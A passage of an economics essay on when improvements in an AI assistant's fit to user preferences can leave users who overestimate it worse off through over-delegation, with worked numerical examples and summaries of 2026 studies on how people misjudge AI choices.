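# When better-aligned AI makes some users worse off through misjudged delegation

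## Delegation, user welfare and why accurate beliefs protect the user

Delegating to an AI system means letting it make a decision or do a task in place of the user, either outright or with less checking than the user would otherwise do. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes Amazon's Buy for Me, which completes purchases from outside merchants on request, and Meta's Muse, which researches products and buys them once the user approves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) points to uses in financial trading, hiring and pricing. As these systems improve, they should mostly leave their users better off. But a user with a wrong idea of the system may respond to an improvement by handing over decisions they would have done better to keep, and the losses on those decisions can be larger than the gains on all the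 others.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a user makes 100 household purchases a year and can delegate any of them to a shopping assistant. Choosing by hand always finds the right product but takes time, worth between almost nothing on the quickest purchase and $10 on the most tedious, spread evenly across the purchases. The assistant takes none of the user's time, but each of its picks is worth $8 less to the user than the user's own choice. Knowing this, the user delegates only the 20 purchases that would take more than $8 of time each, and ends the year $20 better off than if they had chosen everything by hand. An update then cuts the shortfall to $6 on every purchase. Impressed by the first few parcels, the user believes the shortfall is only $1, delegates 90 purchases, and ends the year $45 worse off than if they had chosen everything by hand.

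Here, "alignment" means only how close the system's choices come to those the user would want. The update made the assistant better aligned in this sense, which doesn't cover the wider question of whether AI systems are safe. User welfare is the value of the outcomes to the user minus the time, attention and effort the user puts in, all judged by the user's own aims.

Output is a poor measure of welfare. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to add to an AI tool's contribution, knowing that the tool sometimes fails. A more proficient tool that fails just as often can lower their average output, because they put in less effort and so produce less when it fails. But they reduce their effort knowingly, and at a given level of skill the effort they save is worth at least as much to them as the output they lose, so the drop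 in output is not evidence that they are harmed.

The shopper's problem was a misperception, a belief about the system that is wrong on average. The benchmark is a well-informed user with the same aims and costs but correct beliefs. A user over-delegates when they delegate more than the well-informed user would.

### Worse off than what?

"Worse off" can mean worse off than with the older system, than with no system, or than a well-informed user would be with the same system. The shopper who handed over 90 purchases was worse off in all three senses, but a smaller mistake can leave a user worse off in some senses and not others.

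| Assistant | Shortfall the user expects | Purchases handed over | Yearly gain over shopping by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (true shortfall $8) | $8 | 20 | $20 |
| New (true shortfall $6) | $6 | 40 | $80 |
| New | $3 | 70 | $35 |
| New | $2.50 | 75 | $18.75 |
| New | $1 | 90 | −$45 |

A user who expects a $3 shortfall from the new assistant gets less than half of what a well-informed user gets, but still gains from the update. At 75 purchases, the update leaves the user slightly worse off, though still better off than with no assistant. Past 80 purchases, the user would be better off without the assistant.

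An experiment that gives some people an assistant and others nothing can show that the assistant hurts its users, but showing that an improvement to the assistant hurts them requires comparing two versions. He et al. make both kinds of claim. The two are easy to confuse in the worked example behind their main result, because welfare is the same with the older model, with no model, and for the well-informed user.

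### Why a well-informed user cannot lose

Let U(d, q) be the user's welfare when they delegate an amount d to a system of quality q, and suppose that raising q never lowers U at any fixed d. A user who had picked the best d for the old system can keep it after the improvement and do at least as well. They move to a different d only if it is better still, so the improvement cannot make them worse off.

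The argument uses the user's correct beliefs only at the last step, to show that the change in d is for the better. A user who never changes d is also safe, however foolish their choice of d. A shopper who hands over 90 purchases whatever the version loses $225 a year with the old assistant and $45 with the new one. He et al. make the same point about their own model, in which an improvement on every problem cannot hurt a user with correct beliefs, or one who follows a fixed rule for delegating, "even if irrational". A better assistant therefore harms users only if they hold a wrong belief and also change how much they delegate.

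Calculus shows how the two combine. Let W be the welfare the user actually ends up with, once d has responded to q. Then

$$\frac{dW}{dq} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial q} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial d}\,\frac{dd}{dq}$$

The first term is the direct effect of a better system on the decisions the user already delegates. The second is the indirect effect, through the change in how much they delegate. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, sets out this split and the standard reason why the indirect effect is zero for someone who chooses optimally. At the best d, the last purchase delegated loses as much in poor fit as it saves in time. Delegating slightly more or less therefore has almost no effect on the user's welfare, so only the direct effect remains. Economists call this the envelope theorem. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, proved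 that the formula holds for choices of any kind, at any point where the value has a derivative, so it also covers a yes-or-no choice about delegating.

Someone who over-delegates loses on the last purchase they hand over, rather than breaking even. In the shopping example, the user hands over every purchase that would take time worth more to them than the shortfall they expect, so their loss on the last one is the true shortfall minus the expected one. A user who expects a $3 shortfall when the true figure is $6 hands over 70 purchases and loses $3 on the last. If the assistant improves by ten cents a purchase, the user gains $7 across those 70 purchases. But if their expected shortfall also drops by 30 cents, they hand over three more purchases, lose about $3 on each, and end up roughly $2 worse off overall.

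A wrong belief about the assistant is not enough to make an update harmful. Suppose the user always estimates the shortfall $3 too low. With the old assistant they delegate 50 purchases and lose $25 a year, and with the new one they delegate 70 and gain $35. The mistake costs them money under both versions, but the update still benefits them because their estimate changed by as much as the true shortfall did. In this example, an update does harm when the user's opinion of the assistant improves much more than the assistant does, or when the assistant is so poor that a well-informed user wouldn't use it.

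A small overreaction does little harm to a user who starts from roughly the right amount of delegation, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Handing the new assistant five purchases too many costs the user $1.25 a year, while fifty too many costs $125. Serious losses come from a large jump in delegation, or from a further increase by someone who was already delegating too much.

Farhi and Gabaix, in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, derive the same extra term for consumers who misjudge prices or their own interests. An improvement in AI can hurt a user who delegates too much, and they work through the reverse case, in which a price increase helps a smoker who buys too much. The smoker buys a pack a day and undervalues the future damage to their health by $10.50 a pack. If the price rises by a dollar, an ordinary consumer would be a dollar a day worse off. The smoker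 cuts back by 0.14 packs a day, which avoids $1.47 of harm they had been ignoring and leaves them 47 cents a day better off.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The argument considers one user at a time and holds everyone else's behavior fixed. It therefore leaves out some real ways that better AI can make people worse off even when their beliefs about it are correct.

Delegation may change prices. Ichihashi and Smolin (2023), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption*, study a buyer who relies on an algorithm's recommendations and a seller who knows this. They find that a more precise algorithm raises the highest price that can arise in equilibrium. Guo and colleagues find that prices can also rise when an agent picks the best product for every shopper. In their model, people who compare products themselves give too little weight to differences in quality, which holds prices down. The agent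 gives quality its full weight, so sellers of better products can charge more, provided the cheap alternative is a weak enough substitute. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, let prices adjust in a market where the competing firms are all of one type. Lower search costs then do not leave consumers as a group worse off, but search that reveals more about each product can, by weakening competition between the firms.

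Users also affect one another. Lucier and colleagues imagine people hiring caterers through AI agents that check the details first. If the platform records only that a caterer failed a check, and not which check, later customers may wrongly give up on a caterer that would have suited them. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a broader effect, in which each person's effort to learn adds a little to the knowledge everybody draws on, but nobody counts that contribution when deciding how much effort to make. For people without biases or a mistaken model of the world, they say, cutting effort in response to good AI advice "cannot harm their utility statically". Over time, though, the shared stock of knowledge can shrink, and beyond some level of accuracy better AI lowers everyone's welfare. Something similar can happen within one person, who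 may be less skilled later after making less effort now.

Guo and colleagues also describe a case closer to misperception, which they call an alignment paradox. A shopper used to choose between a premium product and a cheap one, and bought the premium one. An AI assistant now shows the premium product next to a mid-range one. It ranks the two correctly, and the premium product's price has fallen. But the premium product's extra cost stands out next to the mid-range one, so the shopper switches and loses more in quality than they save. The changed choice harms the shopper, as in the second term of the formula. But the shopper's error is in weighing price against quality, so more accurate beliefs about the assistant would not fix it.

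The remaining condition is that a rise in q must help at every d. A uniform improvement is a change that makes the system at least as good on every task, while an average improvement makes it better overall but may add new errors on some tasks. The benchmark covers only uniform improvements.

Suppose an assistant's mistakes cost the user $2 per grocery order and $20 per travel booking, while doing the job by hand takes $5 worth of time for groceries and $10 for travel. A sensible user delegates only the groceries and saves $3 an order. An update then changes the cost of mistakes to $8 for groceries and $4 for travel. With equal numbers of orders and bookings, the average falls from $11 to $6. A user who keeps delegating only the groceries now loses $3 an order compared with doing them by hand. A well-informed user takes the groceries back, delegates the travel and saves $6 a booking. Someone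 who never travels is worse off than before even if well informed, because the saving on groceries is gone, but correct beliefs still keep that person from delegating groceries at a $3 loss.

An improvement can therefore hurt a misinformed user in two ways. After a uniform improvement, the user loses by responding too strongly, so that the negative indirect effect outweighs the positive direct effect. After an average improvement, the user can lose by not responding, because the direct effect is negative on the tasks this user delegates and the user doesn't make the shift in delegation that would have compensated for it.

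### Misperception and honest uncertainty

A well-informed user has accurate probabilities for what the system will do, even if they can't predict its next action. Some decisions they delegate will still turn out badly through bad luck. This doesn't by itself mean they over-delegated, because over-delegation depends on what the user had reason to expect.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when a rational person should delegate to an agent whose aims and knowledge they are unsure of. In one example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 to her on average and leaving it shut is worth 0, so she would open it. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding for her, but he is equally likely to value every payoff 4 higher than she does or 3 lower.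 If Bob decides, Alice's average payoff over the twelve equally likely cases is 1.92. His extra knowledge doesn't quite make up for his different tastes, so Alice should keep the decision.

We can extend the example by making Alice uncertain about Bob's alignment. If Bob shared her tastes exactly, his decisions would be worth 2.33 to her. If she doesn't know whether he does, she should delegate when the chance that he is aligned exceeds one in five. She may therefore delegate to a Bob who is probably misaligned, and regret it, without having made a mistake. She would be misperceiving his alignment only if she had the chance wrong, for example by putting it at one half when it was really one in ten.

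Herrmann and colleagues distinguish delegating one kind of decision from being willing to delegate any decision. Being willing to delegate any decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating one kind can be rational even with a good deal of misalignment, just as people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. Imperfect alignment is therefore not evidence that a user is delegating too much. Herrmann and colleagues add that people can learn by trial and error whether an agent deserves a task, though this works less well as the stakes rise.

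Sometimes there are no odds for a user to be right or wrong about. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a hospital that knows how often a risky treatment helps each group of patients but not whether its AI is working for it or against it. Score each helpful treatment +1 and each harmful one −1, and take a group in which 70% would benefit. Treating everyone yields 0.4 per patient. Letting the AI choose which 70% to treat yields up to 0.7 if all goes well and as little as 0.1 if the AI is hostile. Delegating could therefore gain the hospital 0.3 or lose it 0.3, and in the simplest version of the model the possible gain equals the possible loss in every group. Whether to delegate depends on how much weight the hospital gives the worst case. A hospital that delegates and one that refuses may hold the same beliefs, so neither can be said to over-delegate in the sense used here.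 Over-delegation in that sense requires a fact the user can be wrong about, such as how well the system's picks suit them, how often it fails on a given task, or what the last update changed.

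## How overestimating a system's alignment turns an improvement into a loss

The shopper in the opening example lost money because an update changed their opinion of the assistant far more than it changed the assistant. In the model by He and colleagues, the user underestimates the system's errors by the same proportion before and after the improvement. The user's opinion so improves by less than the system does, yet the user can still end up worse off.

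### The user's three options

As an example of the model, suppose a saver decides each month how much to put into a risky fund. The right amount depends on conditions that change from month to month. The saver can invest their usual amount, find the right amount by researching the conditions, or leave the choice to an AI.

The saver's loss from a wrong amount is the square of its distance from the right one, so a $200 error is four times as bad as a $100 error. The usual amount has a typical error of σ (the square root of the average squared error), so its average loss is σ². Research removes the error but takes time and attention, which count as a loss of c in the same units. This loss varies from month to month, and the saver knows it before choosing. Delegating takes no effort, but the AI's choice has a typical error of b, so its average loss is b².

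The saver's only mistake is about b. They expect an error of rb, with r somewhere between 0 and 1, and therefore a loss of r²b². At r = 1 the saver is well informed, and at r = 0 they expect the AI to choose perfectly. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection, which means expecting an AI's choices to be closer to the average person's than they are. All users have the same tastes in this version of the model, so the average person's ideal choice is also the saver's own. (Users who differ, and who expect the AI to share their particular tastes, come in the next section.)

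The saver picks whichever option they expect to cost least, so they delegate when

$$r^2b^2 < \min\{\sigma^2,\; c\}$$

This is a special case of Proposition 1 in the April 2026 revision of the paper. The proposition also covers research that gives only a noisy indication of the right amount, in which case the saver compares r²b² with c plus the error that would remain after the research.

In Proposition 2, if the AI is more accurate than the saver's habit (b below σ), a well-informed saver delegates every decision whose research cost exceeds b². The misperceiving saver uses a threshold of r²b² instead, and so skips some research that would have been worth doing.

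If the AI is less accurate than the habit, a well-informed saver never delegates. A saver who misperceives the AI's alignment doesn't delegate either, as long as r is above σ/b, because they still expect the AI to do worse than their habit. Suppose the habit is typically $100 off and the AI $150 off. A saver with r = 0.8 expects the AI to be $120 off and correctly keeps their habit, but one with r = 0.6 expects it to be $90 off and starts delegating.

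Example 1 in He and colleagues compares two AIs near that boundary, b = σ/r. The first has a bias slightly above it on every problem, and the second has a bias slightly below it. The saver rejects the first AI and does as well as a well-informed user would. They delegate some decisions to the second, which is better than the first on every problem but still much worse than their own habit, so they end up strictly worse off than with the first.

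### A worked example

Let one unit be $100, and set σ = 1 and r = 0.5. Suppose c follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that low research costs are the most common but 37% of decisions would cost more than $100 to research. The figures below are calculated from the model with these values and do not appear in the paper.

While b is above 2, the saver expects the AI to do worse than their habit. They research a decision when doing so costs less than 1, invest the usual amount otherwise, and lose 0.63 on average. They would lose the same amount without the AI, and so would a well-informed user.

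When b falls just below 2, the AI's error is still almost $200, but the saver believes it is a little under $100, so they hand over to the AI the 37% of decisions they used to settle by habit. The loss on each of these decisions rises from 1 to almost 4, which raises the average loss from 0.63 to about 1.74.

As b falls further, the average loss is

$$L = \left[1-(1+x)e^{-x}\right] + e^{-x}\,b^2, \qquad x = r^2b^2 = \frac{b^2}{4}$$

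The bracketed term is the cost of the research the saver still does. The rest is the loss on the decisions they delegate, which make up a share e⁻ˣ of all their decisions.

| AI's typical error b | Loss the saver expects from delegating | Decisions delegated | Saver's average loss | Well-informed user's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Above 1 | 0% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Just below 2 | 1.00 | 37% | 1.74 | 0.63 |
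| 1.41 (b² = 2) | 0.50 | 61% | 1.30 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.86 | 0.19 | 83% | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 94% | 0.24 | 0.22 |

An improvement that lowers the AI's error from above 2 to anywhere between 2 and about 0.86 leaves the saver worse off than before. The saver gets back to where they started only when the error has fallen by more than half and the AI's average loss by more than four fifths. By then, a well-informed user is already gaining from the AI.

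Once b is below 2, though, every further improvement helps this saver. At b = 1.41 they would be better off without the AI, but they would be even worse off if b went back up to 1.9. In this example, an improvement is harmful only if it takes b from above 2 to below it.

How often this result could arise in practice depends on where that crossing falls. A smaller r makes the jump larger but also moves it to a higher b. He and colleagues' experiment, which the next section describes, puts r between 0.08 and 0.20. At r = 0.15, the saver starts delegating once the AI's typical error falls below 6.7 times that of their habit. Few people would be choosing among systems that poor, so most savers with such a low r would already be delegating before the improvement arrived. From b = 6.7 down to about 0.8, they would be worse off than with no AI, but each improvement within that range would help them.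 Severe misperception therefore makes an AI more likely to harm its users, but it doesn't make improving the AI more likely to harm them.

### Gradual losses

The jump happens because the saver compares the same two quantities, σ² and r²b², for every decision previously settled by habit, and so starts delegating all of them at once. The saver starts delegating previously researched decisions one at a time, as the expected loss x = r²b² falls below the cost of researching each one. With these decisions, an improvement in alignment can also leave the saver worse off, but without a jump.

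Suppose the AI improves slightly, so that x falls by a small amount dx. Let f be the density of research costs and F(x) the share of decisions that cost less than x to research. The saver hands over f(x)dx more decisions. Each used to cost about x in research and now costs b², which equals x/r². On the decisions already delegated, a share 1 − F(x), the saver gains dx/r² each. The loss is larger than the gain when

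$$x f(x)\,(1-r^2) > 1-F(x)$$

This condition also follows from the model but is not stated in the paper. It means that a 1% cut in the AI's average loss harms the saver if it makes them delegate more than 1/(1 − r²) percent more decisions. That threshold is 1.33% at r = 0.5, and it is never below 1%, however wrong the saver is.

With the exponential costs used above, the condition would need x to be above 1.33. The saver stops delegating at x = 1, so it never holds. But suppose instead that research costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Research is then always at least as good as habit, so there are no habitual decisions to hand over at once, and no jump. The saver's average loss is 0.50 at b = 2. It climbs steadily to 1.14 as b falls to 1.51, and only gets back to 0.50 at b = 0.76. Every small improvement between 2 and 1.51 makes this saver a little worse off. (He and colleagues assume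 that costs can take any positive value, so this example falls slightly outside their model, but a thin tail of higher costs would barely change it.)

Gradual losses occur only if many of the saver's decisions have research costs near the point where the saver switches between research and delegation. That seems plausible for someone whose decisions are all similar, but less plausible for someone who uses the same AI for everything from groceries to a mortgage.

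### Four premises

Put generally, an improvement leaves a user worse off in this way when four things are true:

1. The user underestimates the loss from delegating.
2. The improvement leads the user to delegate more.
3. The newly delegated decisions go worse than they would have in the user's own hands.
4. The loss on those decisions is larger than the gain on the decisions already delegated.

A user's decision to delegate depends on how they think the AI compares with their own alternatives. The model assumes that the saver knows exactly how good their habit is and how much research would cost. A saver who thought both their habit and the AI were twice as accurate as they are would stop relying on habit when b fell to 1, which is just when the AI starts to beat it. So people who overrate both an AI and themselves may delegate about the right amount.

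There is good evidence that people misjudge how well an AI will choose for them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them later. For each person, they gave the earlier choices to one agent and the written instructions to another, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On 13 new pairs, the agent given the earlier choices matched 74% of the person's own choices, the agent given instructions matched 71%, and an agent with no information about the person matched 65%.

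Each participant also had to pick one of the two agents to choose on their behalf, with real money at stake. Among participants for whom one agent did better than the other, only 56% picked the better one, which is statistically no different from chance. Those who picked the agent with their written instructions believed on average that it was the better of the two, but it was the worse. These results show that participants misjudged which agent fit them best, but not that they overestimated alignment in general, as the model requires. The next section has more direct evidence of that.

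**Delegating more after an improvement.** An improvement cannot make users worse off if they follow a fixed rule for delegating, like the shopper who handed over 90 purchases whatever the version. If the saver always hands over every decision that would cost more than 1 to research, their average loss is high with both versions but falls from 1.89 at b = 2.1 to 1.59 at b = 1.9. If the saver compares the options instead, their average loss rises from 0.63 to 1.69 over the same change. They do better than the rule-follower with the old version because they don't use it, but they start delegating after the improvement.

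People seem to delegate based on how well they expect an agent to perform. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 82% chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each worked through 30 problems, deciding each time whether to answer or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, depending on the type of task. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted their delegation better than their self-confidence did.

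But after each result, participants changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in the right direction by only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. Slow updating delays the response to an improvement, which could help the saver. A saver who kept avoiding the AI until its error was below 0.86 would never use it in the harmful range. Biswas and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after every problem, which rarely happens when the right choice depends on the user's own tastes.

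In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against a simple link between alignment and delegation. They measured the values of 121 people and built three AI advisors for each person. One advisor matched the person's values in both its recommendations and its reasons, while the other two each matched in only one of these respects. After reading the advisors' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, participants said which, if any, they would use for new tasks. They chose no advisor 12% of the time when the task was to give advice, 27% when it was to draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it was to act on their behalf. When participants did let an advisor act, they chose the fully aligned one about as often as each of the others.

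If that held generally, better alignment would not lead users to delegate more, and the result could not occur. I would not generalize that far, because the tasks were hypothetical and participants chose without seeing how the advisors would handle them.

Every participant saw the same three kinds of advisor, so the experiment could not show whether better-aligned advisors would have lowered the refusal rate.

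**Doing worse than the user would have.** In the model, this premise always holds for decisions that the saver used to research. The saver hands over a decision when its research cost is just above r²b², and then loses b², which is more than that cost. For decisions that the saver used to settle by habit, the premise holds whenever b is above σ. This is always true at the boundary, where b equals σ/r, which is greater than σ.

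The model assumes that research always finds the right answer, which makes the premise easy to satisfy. The AI can then spare the saver effort, but it can never choose better than they would after doing the research. In medicine or law, an AI might often choose better than a user who had done the research, which is one reason Herrmann and colleagues accept some misalignment in an agent that knows more than the user.

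In the general version of the model, suppose research removes only half of the saver's average squared error, and keep the other numbers as before. Without the AI, the saver loses 0.89 on average. At b = 2, the loss jumps to 2.71. This jump is bigger than before because a saver who learns less from research relies on habit for more decisions, and so has more to hand over. But as b falls, the saver recovers sooner, at b = 0.95 instead of 0.86. An AI that outperforms the user's best efforts therefore still does harm while it is poorly aligned, but over a shorter range of b.

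Ellis and Huang's match rates suggest that delegated choices often differ from the user's own. Their agents matched 95% to 99% of choices on the easy lottery pairs, where one option was clearly better, but only 66% to 69% on the hard ones. People have most reason to delegate hard choices, where the match is worst. However, the two lotteries in a hard pair were closer in average value, so choosing the "wrong" one usually meant a smaller loss.

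Someone who delegates nothing before the improvement has no gains to offset the new losses, which is why the jump in the worked example does so much harm. This suggests that the people most at risk are those whom an improvement persuades to start delegating a kind of decision. Someone who already delegates most decisions of that kind gains on all of those and has few left to hand over.

Whether an improvement leaves existing users worse off depends on how strongly their delegation responds to it. The condition for gradual losses gives the threshold that this response must exceed. None of these three experiments measures the response. An experiment could do so by giving people versions of an AI that differ in how well they fit the user, and recording how many decisions people delegate to each.

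### Objections to the model

The saver either leaves a decision entirely to the AI or makes it alone, but people may not behave like that. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Many respondents wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

All-or-nothing choices can still result from an ordinary weighing of gains and losses. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate a task and how carefully to check the results. At any given level of checking, each extra task delegated brings the same gain or loss as the last. The worker therefore does best by delegating everything or nothing, and a small change in the AI can flip the choice. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with the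 square of the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of the time. This smooths the jump, but delegation still does harm in much the same circumstances. The harm in their model falls on the employer, whose interests differ from the worker's, so the model supports the claim that delegation can jump but not the claim that users end up worse off.

A variant of the saver's problem that leaves out research shows how partial reliance affects the user. Suppose the AI's errors are random, and the saver invests a weighted average of the AI's figure and their usual amount. They choose the weight that would be best if the AI's typical error were half its true size. With a useless AI, the saver ignores its figure and loses 1. As the AI's typical error falls to 2.8, the saver's loss rises to 1.33, and it returns to 1 when the error reaches 1.4. For an all-or-nothing saver with the same belief,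 the loss would jump from 1 to 4 at b = 2.

Partial reliance makes the harm much smaller but doesn't remove it. In this variant, which again is not in the paper, an improvement can hurt only a saver who believes the AI's typical error is less than about 71% of its true size, whereas with all-or-nothing choices any underestimate makes harm possible.

The saver can average in this way only if they see the AI's figure before the money moves. He and colleagues' model doesn't allow that, because the user first decides whether to delegate and the AI's choice then takes effect. This matters a great deal in the paper's Example 1, where the AI has the same bias on every problem. Suppose the AI always invests $200 too much and the saver believes it invests $100 too much. If the saver saw the figure, they would subtract $100 and end up $100 over, which is no worse than their habit. If they subtracted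 half the bias b at every level of bias, their loss would be b²/4. Every improvement in the AI would then help them, although they would still be worse off than with no AI while b was above about 1.6.

A bias that varies unpredictably between problems is harder to correct, and a saver who hasn't done the research may see nothing wrong with the figure. Checking also takes effort, and people may check less as a system improves, as a later section discusses. The model fits best where an AI acts before anyone reviews its choice, or where the user couldn't tell a good choice from a bad one.

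The sharp jump in the worked example also depends on every saver having the same r and the same σ. Suppose instead that r is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The savers with the lowest r start delegating when b falls to 2.5, and those with the highest r start only when it falls to 1.67. The savers' average loss rises gradually, from 0.63 at b = 2.5 to about 1.55 at b = 1.67, before falling. Huang and colleagues find similar smoothing when they let tasks vary in difficulty.

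The savers in this group each still face a jump, but at different times. A company that tracked only average results might see a slow decline over several updates that it couldn't trace to any single one. If most savers were already delegating when an update arrived, their gains could even raise the average while those who had just started delegating lost.

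## How far people misjudge what an AI would choose for them

The saver in the model overestimates how well the AI's choices will suit them. An experiment by He and colleagues tested whether real people make this mistake by paying them to predict an AI's choices. In January 2025, the researchers recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant first made nine decisions that affected their own pay. They chose how much to bet on two gambles, how much extra money would make them wait another month for a payment, and how much to give to a stranger under four sets of terms. The other two decisions were in games of strategy. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. In the other, everyone picked a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to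 two-thirds of the average.

Participants then learned that a chatbot had answered the same problems thousands of times, with instructions to choose on behalf of a busy user. They saw the exact instructions but not the name of the model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each problem, they predicted the chatbot's average answer and earned ten cents if they were within 10%. They received no feedback until the end.

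### Predictions close to the average person's choice

In the simplest problem, participants divided 100 tokens between themselves and a stranger. They gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49.

| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction of the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
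| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days in place of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 |
| Rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

The accuracy score shows whether the average prediction was closer to the AI's choice or to people's own. If H is people's average choice, A the AI's and P the prediction, then

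$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|P-H|}{|P-H|+|P-A|}$$

A prediction scores 1 if it matches the AI and 0 if it matches the average person. In the model, this score estimates r, the fraction of the AI's bias that users anticipate. The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and every 95% confidence interval lay below 0.5. About 11% of participants copied text from the page at least once, perhaps to ask a chatbot for the answer. Excluding them lowers the scores to between 0.05 and 0.17.

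Even these low scores may be too high, because the formula doesn't account for the direction in which participants expected the AI to differ from people. GPT-4o bet much less than people did on the 35% gamble, but participants predicted that it would bet more. The average person's bet would have been a more accurate prediction, yet theirs still scored 0.15. If direction counted, the estimate of r for this problem would be −0.22.

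In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted what other people would choose. These predictions were much more accurate. Participants expected others to give 24 out of 100 tokens, and the true average was 20. They expected 56% of people to cooperate, and 55% did.

Comparing the two experiments suggests that people adjusted their predictions of generosity little, if at all, when the giver was a chatbot. Participants predicting other people's gifts guessed 3.8 tokens above their own group's average gift, while those predicting the AI's gifts guessed 4.4 tokens above theirs. The comparison is rough, because the second group was older and gave less. Still, the AI predictions may have been slightly closer to GPT-4o's 49 tokens only because people overestimate anyone's generosity, not because they knew anything about AI. In the prisoner's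 dilemma and the waiting problem, participants did expect the AI to differ somewhat from people, and in the right direction.

### Self-projection

Participants also disagreed about what the AI would do, and their predictions followed their own choices. In the 100-token problem, a participant who gave ten tokens more than another predicted, on average, that the AI would give 3.5 tokens more. But GPT-4o had no information about either participant and would have made the same choice for both. This is what He and colleagues call self-projection, which means expecting an AI's choices to resemble one's own more than they do.

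He and colleagues measure this by ρ, the slope of a line relating each participant's prediction to their own choice. The slope was 0.35 in this problem and ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 when the stranger received double. People's inconsistent choices tend to make such slopes look too small. Correcting for this in the gambling and giving problems raised the estimates from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55.

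In the model, a participant's prediction of the AI's choice is a weighted average of the participant's own choice, the average person's choice and the AI's actual choice. For the 100-token problem, the weights are about 35%, 45% and 20%.

The fitted line also shows that some participants underestimated how well the AI would suit them. A participant who kept everything would typically predict that the AI gives away 22 tokens, when it actually gives away 49. One who gave 50 would predict 40, a gap of ten tokens, when the true gap was only one. GPT-4o was more generous than most people, so it matched generous users better than they realized, and these users would be at risk of delegating too little. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who underrates an AI in this way avoids some harmful delegation but also misses some of the gains.

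Participants might have started from their own remembered answers when making predictions. To check, He and colleagues asked them to predict how the AI would divide 200 tokens, a problem participants had not faced themselves. Those who had given ten tokens more in the 100-token problem predicted that the AI would give 8.5 more in this one. Participants' choices in the giving problems explained 11% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained at most 4%. These results fit people projecting their own generosity onto the AI, although some could have scaled up a remembered answer.

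In the September experiment, people projected their own choices onto the AI about as strongly as onto other people. The ratio between the two averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.63 to 1.24. People who used AI at least two days a week projected slightly less than others, by 0.06, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their predictions were no more accurate than other people's, and having a paid subscription made no difference. But most everyday use of a chatbot rarely shows people how it would divide money or place a bet for someone. A later section covers whether more relevant experience would help.

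### Who over-delegates

Differences between users matter even if an AI has no bias. In the 100-token problem, GPT-4o's choice was typically 34 tokens away from a participant's own choice. If it had chosen the average person's 27 tokens, the typical distance would still have been 26. The estimates of r and ρ imply that participants expected a distance of about 17.

Propositions 3 and 4 in He and colleagues' paper work out whom self-projection hurts. Suppose the savers from the previous section differ in how much risk they like, so that the right amount for a particular saver is always θ above the right amount for the average saver (or below it, if θ is negative). The AI always invests what would suit the average saver. It is therefore off by θ for this one, and its choices cost them θ². A self-projecting saver expects the AI to lean toward their own taste by a fraction ρ, and so to be off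 by only (1 − ρ)θ. They delegate when

$$(1-\rho)^2\theta^2 < \min\{\sigma^2,\; c\}$$

where σ is again the typical error of their habit and c the cost of research. This is the same condition as before, with θ in place of b and 1 − ρ in place of r.

Savers whose tastes are within σ of the average are right to delegate some decisions but delegate too many. Those between σ and σ/(1 − ρ) from the average should delegate nothing but still delegate some decisions. Savers beyond σ/(1 − ρ) also overestimate how well the AI would choose for them, but their tastes are so far from the average that they delegate nothing, as well-informed savers would.

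The table below uses the earlier numbers, with a typical habit error of $100 and exponential research costs. It sets ρ at 0.4, near the middle of the estimates. Without the AI, every saver loses 0.63 on average. The figures are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper.

| Distance from the average saver's taste | Delegated by a well-informed saver | Delegated by a self-projecting saver | Well-informed saver's average loss | Self-projecting saver's average loss |
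|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 78% | 91% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| $90 | 44% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
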